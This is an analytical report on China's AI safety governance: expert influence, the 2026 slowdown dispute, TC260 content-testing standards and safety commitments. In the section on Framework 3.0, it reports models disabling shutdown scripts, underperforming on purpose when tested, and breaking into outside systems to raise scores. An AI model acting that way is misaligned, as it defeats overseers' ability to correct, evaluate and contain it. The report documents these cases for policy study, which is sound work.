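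The government gave CnAISDA permission to represent China abroad, but apparently little else. Fu wrote that it had "government support" without saying which part of the government it came from. Singer and his co-authors think the NDRC may have been the sponsor, but they could not confirm it. In mid-2025 they found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees, and its job included testing models from British and other labs, which CnAISDA's did not. Three of CnAISDA's members evaluated models, but they had done so before it existed.

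The Carnegie paper concludes from this that official backing probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global governance, and less from worry about catastrophe. The evidence fits that conclusion, since the network launched in Paris, had a website only in English, and placed no obligations on Chinese labs. Ten jurisdictions already had similar institutes by then, so a government that wanted to join them needed a body to represent it.

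Yet that motive can't fully explain CnAISDA. France and India had announced their institutes in January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have sent a delegation to talk about bias and privacy. Instead, the launch document proposed scientific agreement on red lines and early warning of systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yao, Xue and Fu may have had little influence on the decision to create an institute, but they probably had a good deal of influence on the subject it took up.

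Fu also argued for safety in terms that suited Chinese industry. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the international safety report, had warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu replied that open models may be easier to misuse, but their transparency makes problems easier to find. Many of the world's leading open models are Chinese, so the country's labs would not have to change what they do to accept her argument.

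### How frontier risk entered official texts

The wording of official documents changed over roughly the same years as the scientists' own statements.

| Date | Text | Wording on risk | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue | AI should always be under human control | Official advice |
| October 2023 | Letter that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Oxford | Uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" | Scholars' statement |
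| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, with China among the signatories | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Diplomatic statement |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum | A system for supervising AI safety | Party policy |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch document | Early warning of catastrophic or existential risks | Network's proposal |
| April 2025 | Study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leaders | "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" | Party policy |

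Senior leaders had asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for years before 2021. The Carnegie Endowment judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the danger that people might lose control of a system. It treats the ethical norms as the first hint of frontier risk in policy. Xue, a researcher, had a direct role in the norms as chair of the committee that issued them. But the norms had no legal force, and the binding rules that the CAC issued over the next two years dealt mostly with content.

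The Third Plenum's sentence on AI is more authoritative but much vaguer. The decision placed AI alongside pandemics and cybersecurity as one of several threats to public safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A provincial official then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on controlling general-purpose models. Both safety researchers and censors could reasonably quote the decision in their favour.

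The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session comes closest to the researchers' language, combining a reference to "unprecedented risks" with a plan for monitoring and warning. The session took place two months after CnAISDA's launch, and Singer and his co-authors think this may show the group's influence on the leadership. The timing is consistent with that, but "early warning" is a stock phrase in Chinese disaster management, which officials also use for floods and epidemics. DeepSeek's success that January had also given the leaders a new reason to study AI, independent of the researchers' work.

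CnAISDA's own document shows how a demand can lose precision in official language. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds", meaning that scientists would agree in advance on a level of danger that triggers a response. The Chinese version mentions warnings but not thresholds, and the Politburo's summary gave no threshold either. Such wording lets a regulator promise a warning system without deciding what would trigger it.

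Later texts went further. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control in the second AI Safety Governance Framework, and Xi himself used the term in July 2026. The researchers had been warning about loss of control for years, so the texts do match their views. But by then officials had also encountered the idea through the standards committee, foreign governments and a run of alarming incidents.

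### Diplomacy, advice and binding duties

The researchers' influence looks strongest in diplomacy. Officials need people whom foreign scientists respect, and a ministry official can't easily replace Yao or Zeng. Xue's committee and CnAISDA also gave the researchers documents they could largely write themselves. The state gives up little by including their views in such documents, because a warning about extinction does not oblige DeepSeek to delay a model.

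Safety researchers have had little visible effect on binding rules. Singer and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that CnAISDA had not yet turned its standing abroad into domestic safety policy, especially rigorous evaluations of frontier models. Geopolitechs wrote the same year that much of China's academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. It thought the CAC preferred to work through technical standards and was in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

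Officials may rank the danger lower than Yao does. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. On that view, the sensible policy is to study the problem and discuss it with foreigners without restricting the labs.

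That policy depends heavily on trusting the labs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the Shanghai conference, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Such companies will mostly do what the rules require, so a document without legal force may affect their public statements more than their testing. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, but there are no fines for breaking them.

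In November 2026 the NDRC promised incident disclosure, which is the closest thing to a binding duty. The American break-ins could explain that promise just as well as the researchers' warnings.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Until 2026, Chinese experts could favour stronger safeguards without having to say whether labs should slow down. American lab leaders then made that question hard to avoid. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might be building its own successors within two years and called on the leading labs to slow or pause. A Fudan University centre questioned the company's motives within a fortnight. Its paper *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before the appeal.

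On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. But Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), so to Beijing the essay looked like a proposal to slow China down more than anyone else.

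Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), presented this as an objection to the demand that America curb China's AI. In his published remarks, Guo did not distinguish between that demand and the idea of slowing down, so it is unclear how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down that did not include chip controls.

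Chinese state media attacked the motive behind the essay. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in the *Global Times*, cited experts who argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who didn't were both trying to contain China. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the same newspaper, cited other Chinese experts who were more conciliatory and warned that whoever won the race would still face the risks.

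Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI, the first since 2024. Xiao Qian, who is deputy to both Fu and Xue at their Tsinghua institutes, argued in *Foreign Policy* that sustained talks were strategically necessary because the risks of frontier models cross borders. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion. The governments announced both the dialogue and an incident mechanism after that month's summit in Washington. Xiao's article may have helped shape the agenda, but the leaders had agreed to talk before she wrote it.

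In October a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI in San Francisco and briefed its staff on Chinese safety research. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, relays a Politico report that the talks covered how countries might coordinate to slow the development of the most powerful systems. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. The foreign ministry had condemned fear-mongering a few weeks earlier, but its statement evidently did not stop everyone from discussing a slowdown. However, a small organisation talking to foreigners in California risks less than a professor on a state committee who endorses Amodei in Beijing.

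### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published another essay. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down too. Two days later, Gao Wen gave the best-known Chinese reply at a forum in Hong Kong: "Development is paramount." *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the debate.

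Gao wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This danger is close to the one that worries Amodei, and to the subject of the paper Gao co-wrote in 2021. The two men differ over whether to slow everyone as a precaution or restrain particular systems once they look dangerous.

Xue, who chaired the session, identified the difficulty with Gao's approach when he warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If so, a regulator can't wait for a developer to report that its new model belongs in the restricted group, and somebody has to test the model during training or before release. Gao's principle could therefore justify either strict compulsory testing or doing nothing until a system misbehaves.

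Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Aviation authorities must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, so the comparison, taken literally, implies stricter rules than Amodei's critics may like. Gong also urged China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Without that agreement, the two countries would have little to share through their new alert system.

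### Conviction, caution or selection

Gao, Gong and the foreign ministry all put development first. The scientists may believe in that priority, they may avoid contradicting the government in public, or they may have been given posts and invitations because they already agreed with it. All three explanations predict public agreement, so that agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

According to the newsletter Logogram, Chinese experts generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on request. But they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, so their statements on those questions are a better guide to what they think. Logogram also argues that their warnings are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, since many come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

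By this standard, there is some evidence of conviction. The Fudan centre questioned Anthropic's motives three months before the foreign ministry spoke. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their goals went beyond what he needed to say to support the government. Neither example is conclusive, because the leadership's preference for growth was already well known. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) observed in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

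Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, when China had no official position on it. By mid-2025 he was arguing for stronger safeguards against powerful AI rather than for making AI less capable, though he gave no sign of regretting his signature. The shift may reflect caution, but it could also be a reasonable response to events, since no lab had paused and Chinese models had improved greatly.

The way a forum selects speakers can leave out a view without anyone being pressured. If 30 percent of Chinese AI experts privately favoured a slowdown and a forum chose three of them at random, there would be a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that none of the three favoured one. The chance would be higher if the organisers preferred people with senior state posts and the state preferred to appoint people who put development first. Journalists also select what to report. International Business Times'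 *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) put Gao's phrase in its headline, while Xinhua's Chinese report of the forum's opening day did not mention the argument about slowing down.

Remarks that add to the official position are better evidence of what the experts believe than remarks that repeat it. Gong's call for compulsory incident reporting adds little, because the NDRC had promised something similar a month earlier. Xue's warning was less convenient, because it implies that neither the market nor the companies' own judgement is enough. A change in policy would better test whether the experts meant what they said. If Beijing agreed with Washington to slow down and the same experts endorsed the decision within a week, conviction would become the least likely explanation for their remarks in Hong Kong.

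## Standards committees and the companies that write for them

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, decides how to test whether generative AI meets safety rules and how many bad answers are too many. Staff from AI labs help it write the tests. Xinhua's accounts of the premier's symposiums don't include what founders asked for, but TC260 publishes the names of the organisations and people who drafted each finished standard. These lists are the best documentary evidence that labs take part in writing safety requirements, though they don't show what any lab contributed.

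### From a legal duty to a pass mark

The 2023 rule on generative AI requires public chatbots to respect core socialist values, and its Article 17 calls for a security assessment. Neither provision tells an engineer what to do. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that a technical document from the committee supplies the missing standard for that assessment. The document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), turns the duty into a series of steps:

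1. It lists 31 risks. Eight of them violate core socialist values, such as incitement to subversion and harm to the state's image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.
2. The company writes test questions for its own model. The committee recommends at least 2,000, with no fewer than 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the rest.
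3. The company samples 1,000 of these questions. At least 900 of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. The company then tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of 300 that it should.

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a lab can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions politics.

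The document is not a law, but companies that file a generative AI service with the authorities should assess the service against these requirements and submit the report. If a company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs have to sign it. Regulators can also use the document to judge the service, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade them in some other way to complete its filing.

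Still, a company doesn't have to meet every requirement exactly. It can use a different method if it proves the method is equally safe. If it has tried and failed to meet a requirement, it can explain what it did and how it plans to comply later. The regulator decides whether that is good enough, and those decisions are not public.

### How TC260 makes a standard

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the state standards authority, but the CAC guides its work on AI. TC260's secretariat is in the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, so both main AI regulators, the CAC and MIIT, have a role in it. Companies, universities and state institutes apply to join its working groups. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one of these groups, WG9, is expected to update the overall plan for AI safety standards.

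The generative AI requirements took two routes to publication. One was a technical document, which TC260 can issue quickly by itself. It published a draft on 11 October 2023, and Digital Policy Alert records that comments closed on 25 October. The finished document came out four months later.

A national standard takes longer because the state standards authority must approve the project and issue the final standard. A drafting team writes the text, the public comments on it, and committee members review it before it goes to the authority. In May 2024 TC260 published a draft national standard based on its technical document and took comments until 22 July (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). The authorities issued the final version on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

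The national standard, GB/T 45654, is voluntary (the "T" stands for "recommended"). But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, so companies have much the same reason to follow it as they had to follow the technical document.

Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning, an executive of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told state television that trade bodies could bring users and security companies together to write association standards, some of which might become industry or national standards. CNR's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) carried his remarks. This route lets companies write the first draft, which they can't do through public comment.

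### What changed between the three versions

The main numbers in the generative AI requirements have not changed since TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), but the committee has changed which of them are compulsory and which related steps companies must take. In the table, "clean" means free of the listed risks.

| Requirement | Draft, October 2023 | Technical document, February 2024 | National standard, April 2025 |
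|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on illegal or unhealthy material in a data source | 5%; worse sources go on a blacklist | 5%, checked before and after collection; no blacklist | As in 2024 |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items, at least 96% clean | Same | Same for each type of data, in a reference appendix |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data, at least 98% clean | Same | Same for each type of data, in a reference appendix |
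| Keyword list | At least 10,000 | 10,000 and weekly updates, both recommended | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
| Test questions | At least 2,000 | 2,000 and monthly updates, both recommended | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
| Clean answers | At least 90%, in three separate checks | Same | At least 90%, in two separate checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Same | Same, in a reference appendix |
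| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused | Same | Same, in a reference appendix |

The national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps only the 5 percent limit on bad sources and the 90 percent pass mark for answers in its main text. The other figures in the table are in an appendix "for reference". This gives companies more room to argue for their own methods, though a regulator who wants a number will probably still use the one in the appendix.

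Several other changes helped companies. The 2023 draft required generated content to contain no errors, which no language model could achieve, but the final technical document calls for technical measures that reduce errors. The CAC had softened the generative AI rule in the same way a few months earlier, replacing a demand for true and accurate output with a duty to take measures to improve accuracy.

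The committee also relaxed its requirement on foundation models, the general models that companies adapt for particular uses. The draft barred companies from using unregistered foundation models for research and development. The 2024 document applied the restriction only to services built on another company's model, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits it. This helped companies that wanted to experiment with foreign models. But the 2023 rule had already exempted research, so the committee may just have been matching its text to that rule.

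Some requirements became stricter. The 2025 standard applies the data checks separately to text, images, audio and video. It also requires companies to check regularly for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker control a model's behaviour. If companies had simply been allowed to write their own rules, all the changes would have loosened the requirements.

### The clause on long-term risks

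Only the 2024 document mentions frontier risk. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons. The October 2023 draft lacked this passage, so somebody added it during or after the comment period.

The national standard did not keep this passage. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to Western AI safety institutes, notes that the first draft didn't refer to long-term risks. The final version doesn't refer to them either.

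Three of the five frontier labs were on the drafting list of the document that introduced the clause, and the clause required almost nothing of AI companies because it set no test or threshold. Both facts make it less likely that the companies wanted it removed. A more mundane explanation is that "exercise caution" doesn't belong in a standard that assessors use to mark each requirement as met or not met. Four months after the draft national standard came out, TC260 included many of the same dangers in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which no company has to follow.

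Chinese labs have to count a model's politically unacceptable answers but don't have to measure whether it can copy itself. To change that, a researcher would need to give the standards committee a test as concrete as the one for content, with questions, a sample size and a pass mark.

### Who is on the drafting lists

The table counts the organisations named in two versions of the generative AI requirements and in a more recent text, TC260's draft *General Rules for AI Application Security* (2026). State-backed laboratories count as state institutes, and state-owned banks and telecoms operators count as companies.

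| | Technical document, February 2024 | National standard, April 2025 | Draft guide on AI applications, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | 23 | 8 |
| State institutes | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Universities | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total named | 35 | 41 | 22 |
| Frontier labs present | Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax | Alibaba |
| Frontier labs absent | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Moonshot, Zhipu | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu |

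Companies are the largest group on both lists for generative AI, but most of them don't build frontier models. The 2025 list includes phone makers, a property platform and several cybersecurity firms. Moonshot is on none of the three lists, even though its founder met the premier in April 2026. The founders of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not named as drafters in any of the three texts, so if their labs influenced the requirements, they did it through staff.

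The 2026 guide covers the security of AI applications in general, so it is better evidence of who writes rules for organisations that use AI than of who writes them for labs. Its drafters include data centres belonging to the health, education and emergency ministries and two of the largest state banks. The list ends with "etc.", so other organisations may have taken part.

No comparable list exists yet for a national standard on AI agents. TC260 made agents one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan, and Concordia AI describes a committee report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The standards would cover subjects such as testing agents and managing the risks when several agents work together. Agents are a main product for the frontier labs, so whether the labs appear on the lists for these standards will reveal more than their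 place in a guide for banks and hospitals.

### What a name proves

An organisation's name on a drafting list is good evidence that it had access to the drafting process through a formal role, which a founder does not get by hearing the premier speak. The listing is not evidence that the organisation wrote a particular clause or agreed with the final text.

DeepSeek's listing as a drafter is weak evidence that it shaped the standard. It appears on the 2025 list but not the 2024 one, and the main thresholds were already in the October 2023 draft. Unless DeepSeek took part earlier without being named, it can't have set them. It may have contributed to newer passages, such as those on backdoors, or the committee may have added it after its R1 model became famous in January 2025, when most of the text already existed. The May 2024 draft of the national standard left the space for drafters' names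 blank, so outsiders can't tell when DeepSeek joined.

Zhipu's absence from the 2025 national standard is just as hard to interpret. The company helped draft the 2024 document that the committee based the standard on, so anything it contributed then could still be in the 2025 text without credit.

The lists show more clearly who coordinates the work. CESI comes first on all three, and Yao Xiangzhen is the first individual drafter on each. This suggests that a state institute manages the text and companies contribute to it. Legal scholars also take part. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, is on both lists for generative AI. Hong Yanqing, whose definition of emotional interaction the CAC didn't adopt in 2026, is on the first of those.

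Companies also have a commercial reason to be listed as contributors to a standard. BestHub's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* reproduces an account in which Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, described itself as a primary contributor that had "deeply participated" in the drafting. A bank choosing between suppliers may find such a role reassuring. These accounts confirm that companies value the role, but they are poor evidence of how much work a company did.

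### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has put most of its work on frontier risk into its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee published Version 1.0 in September 2024 and has replaced it with a new version every September since.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | Adds a possible sudden leap in intelligence | Adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding abilities and breaking out of tests |
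| Open-weight models | Flaws in a foundation model can spread to models built on it | More concern about abuse of open-source models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Their own category of risk and a nine-page appendix |

The biggest change is in how the committee writes about loss of control, which in 2024 it treated as a possibility for the distant future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes it partly as something that has already begun. Citing industry reports, it describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to speed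 up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

The framework's description of break-ins matches what American labs disclosed in the summer of 2026, a few weeks before the framework came out, though it doesn't name the models or the companies that made them. Those disclosures may have influenced this part of the text more than any Chinese lab did. If so, a lab can influence another country's safety policy through disclosure of its failures alone.

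Version 3.0 of the framework acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But it also lists the faults of closed models, whose developers set the safety rules alone and whose workings outsiders can hardly check. Fu Ying had made a similar argument for openness in 2025. The passage suits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which release many of their models openly, but it also suits a government that wants the world to use Chinese models, so the passage is weak evidence that the labs influenced the framework.

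The new section on agents is more practical. It divides the risks into misuse of identities and permissions, errors in planning, attacks through the tools an agent uses, and corruption or theft of its memory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the change came about because models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so their mistakes can have physical effects. Wen added that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, much as they use the voluntary standards.

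Some of what the framework covers would not count as safety elsewhere. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain because they could cut China off from chips and software. It also makes innovation the first priority, while calling for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk.

### Who gets credit for the framework

TC260 credits companies with helping to write the framework, but only as a group. Geopolitechs reports that for the first version, the committee gathered opinions from across the AI community to make the text practical and acceptable to industry. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the second version involved professional institutions, research organisations and "leading enterprises".

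For the third version of the framework, Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center, along with other unnamed institutes and companies. The framework's preface doesn't name the companies either. Both named bodies are close to the CAC, which suggests that the regulator kept more control over this text than over the generative AI standard, which lists MIIT's institute first.

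Researchers therefore know less about who shaped China's main document on frontier risk than about who shaped its rules for keyword lists. The "companies" could include both a lab whose engineers wrote the passage on agent memory and a lab that only sent one email.

### The industry ministry's own tests

MIIT also has its own bodies that test AI. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, has evaluated AI products since 2018 and runs Fangsheng, a platform that scores models on safety. Fangsheng tests for violent content, gender bias and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. In February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new version adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

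In July a second body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started work on another benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was looking for companies and experts to help build it. The centre said existing frameworks could not cope with complex safety problems. Its benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The notice appeared on a Monday, with applications due on Tuesday. If that meant the next day, companies already in touch with the centre had a large advantage.

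The July benchmark seems to draw heavily on TC260's work. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the generative AI requirements, and the centre was listed among the drafters of the national standard. This suggests that the benchmark is a new way of testing for risks the requirements already covered. The six dimensions don't include loss of control or help with weapons, both of which CAICT had added to its own benchmark five months earlier.

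The CAC and MIIT are therefore less separate than an organisation chart would suggest. MIIT's institutes help write the CAC's standards, and some of the same companies work with both sides. The two sides differ mostly in what their test results are for. A company needs a satisfactory assessment under TC260's standard to file a public service with the CAC, whereas it can use a CAICT score to impress customers. CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Blue Book* (2026) likewise presents its proposals as a guide for industry rather than a condition for releasing a model.

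Labs can choose whether to take MIIT's tests for deception and loss of control. They can't easily avoid the CAC's tests, but the CAC cares most about content. If the CAC adopted CAICT's frontier tests for its filing process, labs would have to take them seriously without any new law.

### Do companies supply expertise or write tests they can pass?

Officials admit that they need help. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center told state television in September 2026 that China urgently needed better routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. Labs and security companies employ the people who know how to do this testing. Without them, the committee would probably have produced more requirements like the 2023 draft's ban on errors.

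The main argument for capture, meaning that companies bend the tests to suit themselves, is that companies write the questions. A company has to cover all 31 risks, but the recommended minimums add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. It can choose the topics of the other 870 and the difficulty of all 2,000. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 20 percent of hard questions and 2 percent of easy ones. If half the sampled questions are hard, 11 percent of its answers will be bad and it will fail. If only 40 percent are hard, 9.2 percent will be bad and the same model will pass.

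The unchanged pass marks also look suspicious. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but the committee still accepts 100 bad answers out of 1,000. A standard meant to push companies would have allowed fewer. However, the committee calls these requirements "basic", and a minimum for every provider needn't rise with the best models. Keeping the numbers fixed also spares companies from rebuilding their tests with each new version.

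Large companies probably find the requirements easier to meet than small ones. Baidu, Alibaba and the video platform Kuaishou were filtering content long before chatbots became popular, so keeping a list of 10,000 keywords and updating it weekly adds little to their work. A start-up would have to build or buy such a list. The big companies can benefit from the requirements without having asked for them, and regulators had their own reasons to copy a method that already worked on websites.

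But Topsec, Sangfor, 360 and RealAI, which are also on the drafting lists, sell security products or services and gain when the committee requires more checks. Their influence would push the standard towards tests that labs find expensive. The new requirement to look for backdoors could have come from an honest assessment of the danger or from a supplier that wanted to sell a tool for finding them.

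The evidence suggests companies shaped the content rules more through expertise than by capturing the committee. The committee knew what it wanted to prevent, and companies helped it find a workable way to measure that. They may have gained some convenient methods in return, but the CAC kept its list of political risks through all three versions. On frontier risk, companies have less to capture because no test is compulsory. Labs would benefit from the lack of a compulsory test whether or not they had lobbied against one.

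CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the national standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Independent testing would help, and Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR's readers that assessment under the new framework should combine companies' own tests with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators use their own questions in those spot checks, a lab will gain much less from writing easy tests for itself.

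## Voluntary commitments and what labs do without a rule

Chinese labs have to test their public chatbots for banned content, but no known rule makes them test for catastrophic dangers or publish the results. Their voluntary practices can still affect later rules. Officials may decide they don't need to legislate if companies keep a promise, or they may copy the promise into a rule because companies have already accepted the wording. A promise that companies ignore gives officials who want a binding rule a better argument for one.

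China's first AI rules followed a voluntary company pledge from the CAICT-led Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) treats the work on this pledge as the foundation of the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the CAC had asked the alliance to set up the committee that wrote the pledge, so the regulator may have been testing ideas it already meant to impose.

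### The December 2024 commitments

In December 2024 CAICT announced a new set of promises from the alliance, with 17 signatories. Four of the five frontier labs signed: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot did not. The others included Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business and companies belonging to two state telecoms operators. According to the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promised to:

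- put a named leader in charge of AI safety, with a team that assesses risks throughout a model's development and use
- test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults
- protect training data and users' data
- secure their hardware and software, and prepare for incidents
- tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and potential risks
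- study the risks of newer systems, such as agents and robots, and share the findings

Most of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both groups promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can do, and an internal organisation for safety.

The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ most in what happens when a test goes badly. The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines, meaning levels of danger that a model should not reach, and to plan what they would do if one did. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to have procedures for reducing risks. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If it had kept the Seoul promise, it would already have decided whether this was bad enough to stop the release. If it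 had kept the Chinese promise, it would have a team and a procedure, but might still have to decide with a launch date approaching.

The Seoul text was not especially strict on transparency either. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to tell governments more than they told the public.

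### Founders, CAICT or Seoul?

The content of the Chinese commitments seems to have come largely from abroad. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul commitments, which appeared seven months earlier. The Chinese companies also knew about the Seoul text, because its creators had approached them before the summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier lab to sign in Seoul.

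CAICT and the alliance did the organising. Singer thinks Chinese institutions often launch their own version of an international idea in the Party's vocabulary, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy at home. This would explain why CAICT wrote a separate text instead of urging companies to sign the existing one.

There is no public evidence that a lab founder proposed the commitments, but companies may have influenced the details. The Chinese text includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matter a great deal to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and leaves out the red lines, which could have delayed their models. However, Singer attributes the omission to the government's desire to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Because the labs and the government wanted the same thing, the omission doesn't show which of them was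 responsible.

### The 2025 version and DeepSeek's absence

CAICT updated the text in July 2025, and its head, Yu Xiaohui, presented the new version at a CnAISDA session during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is the network that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. The Chinese announcement lists Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute under MIIT as joining Yu, but no companies.

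Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two versions. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh promise commits companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety. At the same session, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The text he presented doesn't list the frontier risks companies must prevent, so a company could keep the sixth promise without testing for any of the dangers he described.

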